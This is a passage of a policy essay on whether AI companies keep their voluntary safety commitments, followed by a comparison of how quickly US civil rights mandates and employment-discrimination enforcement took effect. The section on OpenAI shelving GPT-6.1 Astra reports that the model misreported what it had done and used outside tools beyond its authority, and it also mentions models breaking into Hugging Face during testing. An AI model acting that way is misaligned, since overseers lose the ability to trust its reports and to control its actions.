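Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each triggered by a capability threshold. ASL-3 requires better protection of model weights against theft, and measures against people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic activated these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and published a report on them that month. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, automated filters that check users' prompts and the model's replies and block dangerous content. The company acted although no outsider had caught it breaking a promise. The best account of why it did so is its own. When it later revised the policy, it said that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

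This is the best evidence among these cases that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. The policy had described the safeguards in advance, but it was unclear whether Anthropic's models had reached the threshold for applying them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have declared that its models had not reached the threshold. Anthropic says that in such cases it took the precautionary view and applied the safeguards.

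But this account comes from Anthropic, and a company whose leaders worried about biological weapons might have built the filters without a policy. Anthropic says that some competitors have since adopted similar classifiers. It describes the costs to its operations as "reasonable", though Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, stressed how much effort the safeguards had taken. The episode therefore shows that Anthropic followed its framework when doing so took considerable effort but was manageable.

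### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Nine months later, Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in the same policy. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop work if the safeguards were not ready.

A footnote had always qualified the pledge, and Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, describe how the exception widened. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic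 did not correct them.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge and divided the policy's safeguards into two groups. Anthropic commits to the first group, which includes the ASL-3 protections already in place, whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as protecting model weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic previously started from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors lagged behind. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

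Anthropic offered more openness in return. It is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where they work better and cost about the same.

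Nobody had to uncover the change, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons at length:

- Tests cannot yet show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold, which weakens the case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- No company may be able to meet the highest security levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which calls its strictest standard "currently not possible".

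In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition". It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund's summary of Anthropic's case, the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

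The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some now consider every AI lab's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund worry more about future decisions. They argue that if Anthropic had released a model in breach of a pause pledge, it would have faced a public outcry and perhaps regulators, but that a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will attract less attention. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. They say the company could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before it deployed its most capable models. If competition is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign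 harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Williams and Freund still came to support the revision, though their first reaction was negative. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much its model added to the danger. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. But a pledge can affect a company's work without causing a pause. If missing a deadline means halting development, staff have a reason to finish the safeguards in time, which is roughly how Anthropic says the policy worked before May 2025. The company hopes the Roadmap will apply the same pressure, but missing a nonbinding goal has much milder consequences than stopping development.

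The revision also seems at odds with Anthropic's commitment at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. That commitment has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But the opening of the same text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, which Anthropic did. Companies may therefore have a way out of the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments.

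Competition explains this decision better than the framework does, and Anthropic largely agrees. Anthropic also says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking the pledge. Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July 2026 the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta too, but that does not show that those companies were following Anthropic. Semafor notes that the head of Google DeepMind had recently voiced the same doubt that any one company could slow down without regulation.

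### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account, describes this as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety concerns. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

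OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was not always truthful with users about what it had or had not done. It also tended to go ahead with work without asking for permission, and in some cases it tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. The new model was less lazy but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authority.

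It is harder to tell which commitment OpenAI was keeping by shelving the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) both quote Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In the published quotations, Jain did not connect this bar to a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Without a published figure for acceptable deception, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results, or whether earlier models would have met it.

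OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. It had been under scrutiny since July, when its models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during testing, and it had disclosed further incidents since. Earlier in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call to slow AI development. The announcement came the day before the company held its annual developer conference and signed the White House accord. A new model that exceeded its authority in public would have been very embarrassing that week. It would also have been a poor product, since few businesses want software that misreports its own work.

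The decision left OpenAI with one fewer model to sell, but it had alternatives. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before and said more would follow soon. It planned to focus on making future models safer and expected them to be more capable still. A spokesperson also promised to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry.

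The case is good evidence that internal testing can stop a launch at a late stage, but weaker evidence that a published framework can, because public pressure, commercial sense and an unpublished standard were also reasons for the same decision.

### Which cases reach the public

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure happens, and can show how. Google delayed its safety report by calling a public release experimental. OpenAI avoided publishing a safety report by deciding that its model was not at the frontier. Anthropic revised a promise before its models reached the level at which keeping it would have hurt the company. People who write future commitments can learn from these cases, for example by tying the deadline for a safety report to the day the public gets access to a model.

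Individual cases cannot show how often companies keep, miss or rewrite their commitments, because outsiders learn of some kinds of conduct much more easily than others. Anyone can notice a missing document, but a rushed test becomes public only if someone inside the company talks, as happened with GPT-4o in 2024. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a whistleblower who told the Washington Post that OpenAI staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Testing reportedly took one week. Without the whistleblower, OpenAI would have appeared to outsiders to have tested the model before release in the ordinary way, as it had promised.

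Some gaps in compliance are visible only to specialists, since few readers of a company's safety report would notice that one test had replaced another. The White House commitments specifically mention testing whether a model can copy itself, and Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might come before self-copying.

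The public usually learns of a company's restraint when the company chooses to announce it. Suppose that in one year companies skip promised tests on ten models and hold back four others for safety reasons. If news of one skipped test leaks and the companies announce three of the decisions to hold back, the public sees three acts of restraint and one breach, when there were actually four and ten. Restraint can also go unrecorded, because a company may quietly drop a dangerous model to avoid advertising a failed product.

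To estimate how often companies miss their commitments, researchers have to check every entry on a complete list of companies or releases. The Midas Project did this for the Seoul promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. A similar estimate for late safety reports would require a list of every major model release and the date its report appeared.

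## How fast federal antidiscrimination mandates took effect

The AI cases cannot show how much difference a penalty makes, because almost none of the commitments carried one. American civil rights law allows a better comparison. Between 1964 and 1973, Congress forbade discrimination in hospitals, schools, voting, employment, housing and programmes for disabled people, with different enforcement for each. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covered any institution that received federal money, including hospitals and schools, and Title VII covered employers.

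The table compares the six mandates by time to effect, meaning the time from enactment to a measurable change in the targeted outcome.

| Mandate | Enacted | Who could enforce it, and how | Outcome | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (Title VI) | July 1964; Medicare payments began in July 1966 | Federal health officials, by inspecting hospitals and withholding Medicare money | In compliance: 25% of Southern hospitals in April 1966; 92% of hospital beds nationwide by 30 June 1966 | Two years from the Act, three months from the first inspections |
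| Southern schools (Title VI) | July 1964 | Federal education officials, by withholding money; the Justice Department and families, by suing | Districts with any racially mixed school: 26% in 1964, 99% in 1966. Black pupils in all-Black schools: 99% in 1964, 5% in 1970 | Two years for token change, six for deep change |
| Voting Rights Act | August 1965 | Federal examiners, by registering voters; the Justice Department, by suing and by blocking new voting rules | Black adults registered in Mississippi: 6.7% in 1965, 59.8% in 1967 | Two years or less |
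| Jobs (Title VII) | July 1964; in force July 1965 | The EEOC, by conciliation only until 1972; workers and the Justice Department, by suing | Black share of South Carolina textile jobs: about 5% before 1965, about 20% by the early 1970s | A year or two in this industry; no single date nationally |
| Fair Housing Act | April 1968; strengthened September 1988 | The federal housing department, by conciliation only until 1988; victims and the Justice Department, by suing | Black-white segregation index for cities: about 79 in 1970, 73 in 1980, 67 in 1990 | No clear break |
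| Disability access (Section 504) | September 1973 | Federal agencies, by withholding money | No comparable national series | Three years and seven months before the main rules appeared |

The hospital figures record officials' judgments of compliance, while the voting figures count people. A faster time to effect in the table therefore does not always mean that a mandate did more good.

### Hospitals

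Southern hospitals were still segregated at the start of the 1960s. *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality* (Almond, Chay and Greenstone, 2006) reports that in a 1956 survey of 2,400 Southern hospital administrators, 17 per cent were willing to accept desegregation and 62 per cent adamantly opposed it. Lawsuits had achieved little. In 1963 George Simkins, a Black dentist, and other plaintiffs won a case against two North Carolina hospitals that had received federal construction grants. But the ruling applied only to new and pending grants, so hospitals that had already spent their grants risked no funding by staying segregated.

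For a year and a half after the Civil Rights Act, the government mainly encouraged hospitals to comply. In mid-1965, the US Commission on Civil Rights surveyed 39 hospitals in Southern and border states. Two had largely desegregated before the Act, 11 had made significant changes since, and 26 still discriminated (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020, *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals and the Black-White Infant Mortality Gap*). Macon Hospital in Georgia had merely relabelled its all-Black building as one for welfare patients, most of whom were Black. Black and white patients did not share rooms or wards there.

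The approach changed when Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, was about to start paying hospitals. In February 1966 the government created an Office of Equal Health Opportunity, which had to certify each hospital before the hospital could join Medicare. The office's main requirement was that hospitals assign patients to rooms, wards and doctors without regard to race. From April its inspectors visited hospitals, and local activists and Black hospital workers helped them find out how the wards actually ran.

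That April, the office estimated that a quarter of Southern hospitals complied, and that these held only 11 per cent of the region's beds. By 30 June, the day before Medicare payments began, 92 per cent of all hospital beds in the country were in hospitals that complied. The April figures cover only the South, so compliance there probably rose less than this comparison suggests. But by November the office had certified more than 7,000 hospitals, and only 214 Southern hospitals had given up federal money to remain segregated.

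Title VI did not change between 1965 and 1966, but in 1966 hospitals had to pass an inspection before they could receive a large and continuing source of income. Officials therefore did not have to wait for patients to complain, and hospitals gained nothing by delaying.

Within months the government dismantled the office that ran the inspections. Its successor relied mostly on complaints and reviewed only 300 hospitals on site in 1971. A representative of the American Public Health Association told Congress that some hospitals in the Mississippi Delta rearranged beds before an announced visit to make their wards look integrated. Federal auditors reported in 1972 that overt discrimination had nearly vanished from the four metropolitan areas they examined. But a single public hospital still treated 58 per cent of Atlanta's Black hospital patients, and private hospitals routinely refused to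 let Black doctors admit patients.

Researchers disagree about whether desegregation saved lives. Almond and colleagues studied Mississippi, where some counties had a certified hospital by 1967 and others had none until 1970. They compared each county's death rates before and after certification, allowing for the county's existing trend. Deaths among Black infants aged between 28 days and one year fell by about 6 per 1,000 births, or more than a quarter, in the first year after certification. By the sixth year, they had fallen by about 13 per 1,000. Deaths among white infants showed no similar decline. Almond and colleagues estimate from this and regional evidence that desegregation enabled 5,000 to 7,000 more Black infants to survive between 1965 and 1975.

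Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis for all infant deaths in five Deep South states. When they added year effects, which remove any change that all counties shared in a given year, the benefit disappeared. Their best estimate is that access to a certified hospital raised Black infant deaths by 1.6 per 1,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their results are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.4 per 1,000, while the actual fall between 1965 and 1973 was 14.4 per 1,000. Without year effects, certification seemed to help white infants too, which suggests that other causes were reducing deaths in both groups.

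This is a serious objection to the Mississippi result, but not a conclusive one. Of the 403 counties in the later study, 335 had access by 1967, so the estimate depends heavily on the 68 that gained it later. If Black families in those 68 counties were already travelling to newly opened hospitals elsewhere, the comparison would miss part of the benefit. Krieger, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Unique Impact of Abolition of Jim Crow Laws on Reducing Inequities*, found that Black infant death rates in states with and without segregation laws converged between 1965 and 1969. That fits a region-wide improvement, but so much else changed in the South in those years that hospitals may have contributed little to it.

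### Schools and paper compliance

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate schools by race. Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2007) assembled records from nine states for *From Brown to Busing* and found that, ten years after the ruling, nearly three-quarters of Southern school districts still had no Black pupil in a school with white pupils. Districts were under little legal pressure to comply. By 1964, the main civil rights organisation bringing desegregation cases had helped with only 30, and courts had ordered 7 per cent of districts to desegregate.

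The Civil Rights Act also put federal money at risk. In 1965 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) told districts that they could qualify for it by submitting one of three documents: a court order, a voluntary desegregation plan, or a signed assurance that they needed no plan because they had pupils of only one race or had already desegregated. HEW had too few staff to check what happened in the schools. But it did cut off districts that failed to submit a plan, so almost every district had a reason to send in paperwork.

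Many districts submitted "freedom of choice" plans, under which any pupil could apply to any school. These plans formally treated the races equally but left it to Black families to change the system. Some families faced intimidation, and white schools often rejected the few Black children who applied, using criteria that supposedly had nothing to do with race. White pupils did not transfer to Black schools. Until 1968, a district could comply fully with the law by submitting such a plan.

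*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) reports that the share of Southern districts with at least one Black pupil in a school with white pupils rose from 26 per cent in 1964 to 99 per cent in 1966. But in 1966 only about 18 per cent of Black pupils in the average district went to a school with any white pupils, and in more than half of districts the share was below 6 per cent. Counts of AI companies that have published a safety framework have the same limitation as the 99 per cent figure, because they record only the first visible step towards compliance.

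HEW then set numerical targets. Under its 1966 guidelines, it expected a district that had moved 8 or 9 per cent of its Black pupils to mixed schools the year before to double that share, and one that had moved 4 or 5 per cent to triple it. By that autumn HEW had deferred or ended funding for more than 20 per cent of districts. Enforcement was still patchy, partly because HEW lacked the counts of Black pupils its formula required. In South Carolina, where both years could be compared, HEW deferred money for only about 28 per cent of the districts that seemed to fall short.

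### What the threat to school funding achieved

Money was one of several pressures on Southern districts in 1966. To isolate its effect, Cascio and colleagues used the formula for the large new grants under Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965. In 1966 the average district in their study could receive $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17 per cent of what it had been spending. The formula multiplied a district's number of poor children by half of its state's average spending per pupil. Poor districts therefore stood to gain more than rich ones in every state, and the gap was wider in states that spent more per pupil.

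Suppose the formula pays $900 per poor child in one state and $700 in another. A district where half the children are poor gets $450 per pupil in the first state and $350 in the second, while a district where a tenth are poor gets $90 and $70. The difference between the two districts is $360 in the first state and $280 in the second. If the grants drove desegregation, poor districts should have desegregated more, relative to rich ones, in the first state than in the second. This comparison accounts for anything that poor districts everywhere had in common or that affected a whole state.

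Among 916 districts, each extra $100 per pupil in grant money at risk reduced the probability of token desegregation (under 2 per cent of Black pupils in mixed schools) by 8.4 percentage points and raised the probability of having 2 to 6 per cent in mixed schools by 12.9 points. The money had no detectable effect on the probability of exceeding 6 per cent. The districts that responded did roughly what HEW required and no more. Larger grants did not predict more desegregation in 1964, before the programme existed, which makes it more likely that the money caused the difference.

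The grants explain about 36 per cent of the move away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966, so other pressures, such as the threat of lawsuits, must explain most of it. Cascio and colleagues also calculate that the average district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil, over 70 per cent of its budget, to go beyond tokenism. This figure extrapolates far beyond the grants on offer, but it suggests how strongly white school boards resisted even a small change. It also reflects weak enforcement. If a district that fell short had a 28 per cent chance of losing a grant of $277 per pupil, its expected loss was only about $78 per pupil. A certain loss would presumably have moved more districts.

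At first, a court order could protect a district from HEW's demands, because HEW accepted any final desegregation order as proof of compliance and many judges had required very little. In 1966 the median district under a court order had 2.5 per cent of its Black pupils in mixed schools, compared with 5.6 per cent for other districts. A federal appeals court observed that many districts seeking refuge in the courts "had not moved an inch toward desegregation".

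The courts then raised their standards, partly by adopting HEW's. In *Green v. New Kent County* (1968) the Supreme Court required plans that would actually produce schools without a racial identity, and in *Alexander v. Holmes County* (1969) it told districts to end dual school systems at once. Segregation fell most in these years. In 1968, 72 per cent of pupils in the average district would have had to change schools for every school to match the district's racial mix. By 1970 the figure was 25 per cent, although President Richard Nixon's administration had stopped withholding funds in 1969.

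But the threat of losing federal funds had already led some districts to desegregate without a court order. About half of the fall in the share of Black pupils in all-Black schools came before *Green*. For each additional $100 at risk in 1966, districts were about 10 percentage points less likely to be under a court order in 1970, and those with more at risk were no less desegregated. The funding threat therefore let the courts concentrate on other districts, and HEW's guidelines gave judges a common standard to apply.

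### Voting

Congress first tried weaker enforcement of voting rights in the same states. Laws of 1957, 1960 and 1964 relied mainly on the Justice Department to sue local officials one area at a time. When a court struck down one obstacle to registration, officials could invent another. In Dallas County, Alabama, which had about 15,000 Black residents of voting age, four years of litigation raised the number registered from 156 to 383, as the Supreme Court noted in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). In Mississippi, Black registration rose only from 4.4 per cent in 1954 to 6.4 per cent in 1964.

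The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 suspended literacy tests in any state or county that had used one and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. It allowed federal examiners to register voters themselves. It also required these places to get approval, known as preclearance, from the Justice Department or a court in Washington before changing any voting rule.

Two years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, Black voter registration had reached 59.8 per cent in Mississippi and had risen from 19.3 to 51.6 per cent in Alabama, according to the US Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968). Melnick (2011), in *From Enlightened Administration to Adversarial Legalism*, credits these gains to the clarity of the Act's ban on literacy tests and its barrier against new evasions.

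The rise in Black voter registration after August 1965 is some of the best evidence in the comparison that enforcement matters, because the states, the opponents and the way of counting stayed the same. Civil rights groups also ran registration drives, so the Voting Rights Act was not the only cause of the rise. Registration overstates the gain in political power, because some Southern officials adopted measures such as citywide elections, which let a white majority outvote Black neighbourhoods for every seat.

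### Jobs

Engstrom points out in *The Lost Origins of American Fair Employment Law* that before Title VII, roughly two dozen states already had enforceable laws against job discrimination, which gave state agencies exclusive power to enforce them. Presidents had also issued orders on equal employment since 1941, several of which covered government contractors. Rose (1989), drawing on his experience as head of the Justice Department's employment litigation, writes in *Twenty-Five Years Later* that segregation continued with little change despite these laws and orders. Some unions deleted "white only" clauses from their rules but kept excluding Black workers.

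Rose describes how this worked on the loading docks in Memphis, where dockworkers had traditionally been Black. Their pay doubled when the Teamsters union organised the industry in the 1950s. The employer redesigned the job, introduced literacy tests and fired some of its Black dockworkers. After 1957, every dockworker it hired in Memphis was white until Title VII took effect.

The sponsors of Title VII wanted a commission that could order employers to stop discriminating, but they gave this up to win the Republican votes they needed to end a Senate filibuster. The resulting commission, the EEOC, could investigate complaints and try to settle them, but it could not issue orders or sue. It expected about 2,000 complaints in its first year and received almost 9,000. Friends of the agency called it a "poor enfeebled thing", according to Melnick. Workers gained the right to sue employers themselves,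 although civil rights leaders had long regarded private lawsuits as a dead end.

Yet at least one industry changed almost immediately. In *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy on the Economic Status of Blacks*, Heckman and Payner (1989) used South Carolina's annual records of employment and wages by race, sex and industry. Textile mills, the state's largest manufacturing employers, had kept almost all production jobs for white workers for half a century, even through booms and labour shortages. Black employment in the mills began to rise steeply in 1965. Heckman and Payner tested other explanations, including a tight labour market and better schooling for Black workers, and found that they could not explain the timing.

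Heckman and Payner's study is convincing about federal policy as a whole but less so about Title VII. Many mills sold cloth to the armed forces and could lose their contracts under a separate presidential order of 1965, so the pressure may have come from that order. Employers may also have welcomed it. Heckman and Payner suggest that manufacturers used the new federal rules "to do what they wanted to do anyway", which was to hire cheaper labour without being blamed by white workers and neighbours. A law can have this effect even if the agency enforcing it is weak, because it reassures each employer that its rivals must act too. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to argue for regulation that covers all AI developers.

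*The Impact of Federal Civil Rights Policy on Black Economic Progress* (Chay 1998) studies a later change. In 1972 Congress gave the EEOC power to sue and extended Title VII from employers with at least 25 workers to those with at least 15. Some states already covered these small firms, but most Southern states did not. Chay could therefore compare industries and regions where the amendment newly covered many workers with those where it changed little. The earnings gap between Black and white men narrowed by 0.11 to 0.18 log points more at newly covered employers, or roughly 12 to 20 per cent. This measures the effect of coming under the law, not of the EEOC's new power to sue, since larger employers faced that too.

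### Housing and disability access

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) even less power than the EEOC would soon have. HUD could investigate complaints and ask the two sides to settle. The Justice Department could sue over a pattern of discrimination, and victims could sue too, but the law limited punitive damages to $1,000. Many victims never found out that they had a case, because a Black family usually could not tell when an estate agent was lying about a flat being taken.

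Segregation in cities declined too slowly for the Fair Housing Act's effect to stand out. The usual index gives the percentage of one group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same racial mix. *The Persistence of Segregation in the Metropolis* (Logan and Stults, 2011) reports that the index for Black and white residents fell from about 79 in 1970 to 67 in 1990. In 1988 Congress let HUD bring cases before administrative judges, added civil penalties and removed the cap on punitive damages. By 2010 the index had fallen to about 59, no faster than before.

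That does not prove that the 1988 amendments failed, because landlords could stop discriminating long before the index showed it. People seldom move, and incomes, preferences and past segregation also affect where they live. But nothing else in the comparison suggests that housing changed quickly, and Melnick concludes that years of regulation did "depressingly little" to alter housing patterns.

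Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 shows that even a strong penalty needs rules to work. It forbade recipients of federal money to discriminate against disabled people, and the government could withhold funds, as it had from hospitals. But it did not say what a school or clinic had to do about, for example, a building with stairs. HEW did not sign the main rules until April 1977, after a court had ordered it to issue them and protesters had occupied its offices, in San Francisco for more than three weeks. The rules gave organisations three more years to make structural changes. Institutions under Section 504 had no clear test to meet for over three years, whereas hospitals had met theirs within months of its publication.

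### Why voting rights worked best

Pedriana and Stryker (2017) compare voting, employment and housing in *From Legal Doctrine to Social Transformation?* They rank voting rights as by far the most successful and fair housing as a general failure, with employment in between. In their view, neither the agencies' resources nor the strength of white resistance can explain this order. They argue that the laws worked to the extent that officials and courts enforced them for the group as a whole:

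- They looked for disadvantage across a whole group rather than harm to one person.
- They judged a practice by its consequences rather than by the intent behind it.
- They aimed for better results for the group rather than redress for each victim.

Voting law fits this account well. Low turnout triggered federal control, and nobody had to prove that a particular registrar had rejected an applicant out of prejudice. Employment law began with individual complaints, but from 1971 the courts also let workers challenge tests and other requirements that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and were unrelated to the job. Housing enforcement continued to rely largely on individual complaints.

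The record on schools, which lies outside their comparison, also supports them. Freedom-of-choice plans left desegregation to each family, and few pupils changed schools. Districts began to go beyond token numbers when HEW set targets for the share of Black pupils in mixed schools. But they tended to stop near the target, so this kind of enforcement depends on officials setting demanding targets.

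The success of Title II of the Civil Rights Act, which made hotels and restaurants serve customers of all races, fits Pedriana and Stryker's theory poorly. Title II set no group targets, yet Melnick writes that resistance soon collapsed. Violations were easy to see, and Title II freed businesses from state laws that had forced them to segregate. The ban on literacy tests was also a plain prohibition that anyone could check. Clear wording and visible violations may therefore explain part of the success that Pedriana and Stryker attribute to a focus on groups.

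Success was also easier to measure under some mandates than others. Officials can count registered voters or walk through a hospital ward, but to detect discrimination in hiring they need to know who applied and how qualified they were. This difference is partly a result of enforcement, because governments can choose to make some outcomes easier to count. HEW had no good counts of Black pupils in 1966 but had school-by-school figures for 1967, and the EEOC made large employers report the racial makeup of their workforces.

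Fair housing law was also harder to enforce because it had to change the behaviour of countless landlords, agents and lenders, while the Voting Rights Act mostly targeted seven Southern states. But the number of regulated bodies alone did not determine how fast a mandate took effect, since more than 7,000 hospitals won certification within months. Hospitals needed government approval to be paid, and Southern states needed it to change their voting rules, so both had to go to the government. The Fair Housing Act instead required victims to go to the government themselves.

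Political support is the hardest difference to rule out. In 1965, televised violence against marchers in Selma, Alabama, had turned much of the country in favour of voting rights, while many white Northerners who supported the marchers opposed integration of their own neighbourhoods. The same public mood could have produced both a strong law and rapid compliance. But local opposition to desegregation was also fierce in Southern hospitals and schools, yet they changed quickly once they stood to lose money or faced firm court orders. Changes within a single field are therefore more informative than the ranking. Hospital desegregation in 1965 and 1966 and voter registration after August 1965 became much faster when enforcement grew stronger, and public opinion cannot have changed nearly as much in a few months.

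## Agency reviews compared with lawsuits in employment discrimination

Title VII let workers sue over discrimination, and companies with federal contracts also had to follow Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1965. The order required them to take "affirmative action", active steps to recruit, hire and promote people from groups that employers had shut out, and subjected them to compliance reviews. Some workplaces went through a review, some a lawsuit, some both and some neither, so these two tools are easier to compare than whole laws on jobs, voting and housing.

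### How a compliance review works

The order applied to companies that employed about a quarter of the American workforce, according to a Labor Department estimate cited in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017). A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write an affirmative action plan for each workplace and update it every year. In the plan, the company compared the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their share among the qualified people it could reasonably recruit. If 3 per cent of a factory's technicians were black, but 8 per cent of the qualified technicians in the area were, the company had to set a numerical goal and a timetable for closing the gap, and make a "good faith" effort to meet them.

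OFCCP then checked a small sample of these workplaces. A review went through up to five steps:

1. OFCCP told the workplace that it had been selected, and the workplace sent in its plan and its records of hires, promotions and departures.
2. Officials carried out a "desk audit", using these papers to judge whether the plan was adequate and whether the company had tried to follow it.
3. If they saw signs of a violation, they could visit the site, inspect it and read personnel files.
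4. For a minor violation, they asked for a letter of commitment. For a major one, they negotiated a conciliation agreement, which could change how the company recruited, hired and promoted people, and could include back pay for workers.
5. If negotiations failed, OFCCP could take legal action, and the harshest penalty was debarment, a ban on future federal contracts.

In 2004, a busy year, OFCCP carried out 6,529 reviews and collected $34.5 million for more than 9,000 workers. The reviews covered only about 1 per cent of the workplaces under the order. At that rate, a workplace would have about an 18 per cent chance of being reviewed over 20 years.

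A lawsuit starts with someone who believes an employer has discriminated. That person first files a charge with the EEOC and may then go to court. The employer has to pay lawyers and perhaps damages, and may lose business through bad publicity even if it wins.

Kalev and Dobbin explain in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006) that lawsuits and agency reviews put pressure on employers in different ways. A lawsuit makes discrimination expensive, which is the mechanism in Becker's model, while a review is meant to change the routines a company uses to choose people. Suppose a firm's managers fill vacancies by asking friends for names, and nearly all of the friends are white men. After a lawsuit, the managers may choose more carefully for a while but still ask their friends. A reviewer can make the firm advertise its vacancies, and the firm will probably keep doing so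 after the reviewer leaves. Kalev and Dobbin therefore expected reviews to have longer-lasting effects than lawsuits.

### What happened in 814 workplaces

To test this, Kalev and Dobbin combined two sources. The first was the annual reports that large private employers and most sizeable contractors must file with the EEOC, which count workers by race, sex and broad type of job. The second was a 2002 survey that asked managers at a random sample of these workplaces, usually in human resources, when the workplace had first faced a review or a discrimination lawsuit and how many it had faced in total. The data cover 814 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, or 18,474 workplace-years. About a third of the workplaces had been through a review and two-thirds through a lawsuit.

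Kalev and Dobbin measured the odds that a manager was a white woman, a black woman or a black man. They compared each workplace with itself over time (a workplace fixed effect), so lasting features such as its industry or location could not distort the result. They also added year effects to allow for general trends, such as women moving into management. The table gives the change in each group's odds, calculated from their coefficients. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

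| Event | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1971–1980 | +34% | +18% | +28% |
| First review, 1981–1992 | +8% | – | – |
| First review, 1993–2002 | – | – | – |
| Each review, including the first | – | +3% | +3% |
| First lawsuit, 1971–1980 | – | – | – |
| First lawsuit, 1981–1992 | +10% | – | −4% |
| First lawsuit, 1993–2002 | – | – | – |
| Each lawsuit, including the first | +1.5% | +2% | +2% |

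First reviews in the 1970s had by far the largest effects. In the median workplace, white women held 15 per cent of management jobs (odds of 15 to 85), and raising those odds by 34 per cent brings their share to about 19 per cent. Kalev and Dobbin describe the gain once as a rise from 15 to 18 per cent and once as four percentage points, but their coefficient fits the four-point figure. Over the whole period, white women's share in the average workplace rose from 15 to 26 per cent.

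These gains also lasted. When Kalev and Dobbin estimated the effect separately for each period, a first review in the 1970s still raised the odds for black men by 24 per cent in the 1990s, almost the same as in the 1970s. For black women the effect grew from a statistically uncertain 11 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 1990s. For reviews in the 1980s, the same analysis shows a gain for white women and, unlike the table, a gain of about 6 per cent for black men. Both gains had disappeared by the 1990s.

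Each lawsuit had a small effect, but workplaces with any lawsuits had a median of six. Those with any reviews had a median of two. For a workplace where 1.3 per cent of managers were black men, the average in 1971, six lawsuits would raise that share to about 1.5 per cent. Two reviews, the first of them in the 1970s, would raise it to about 1.8 per cent.

### Survivors, memories and selection

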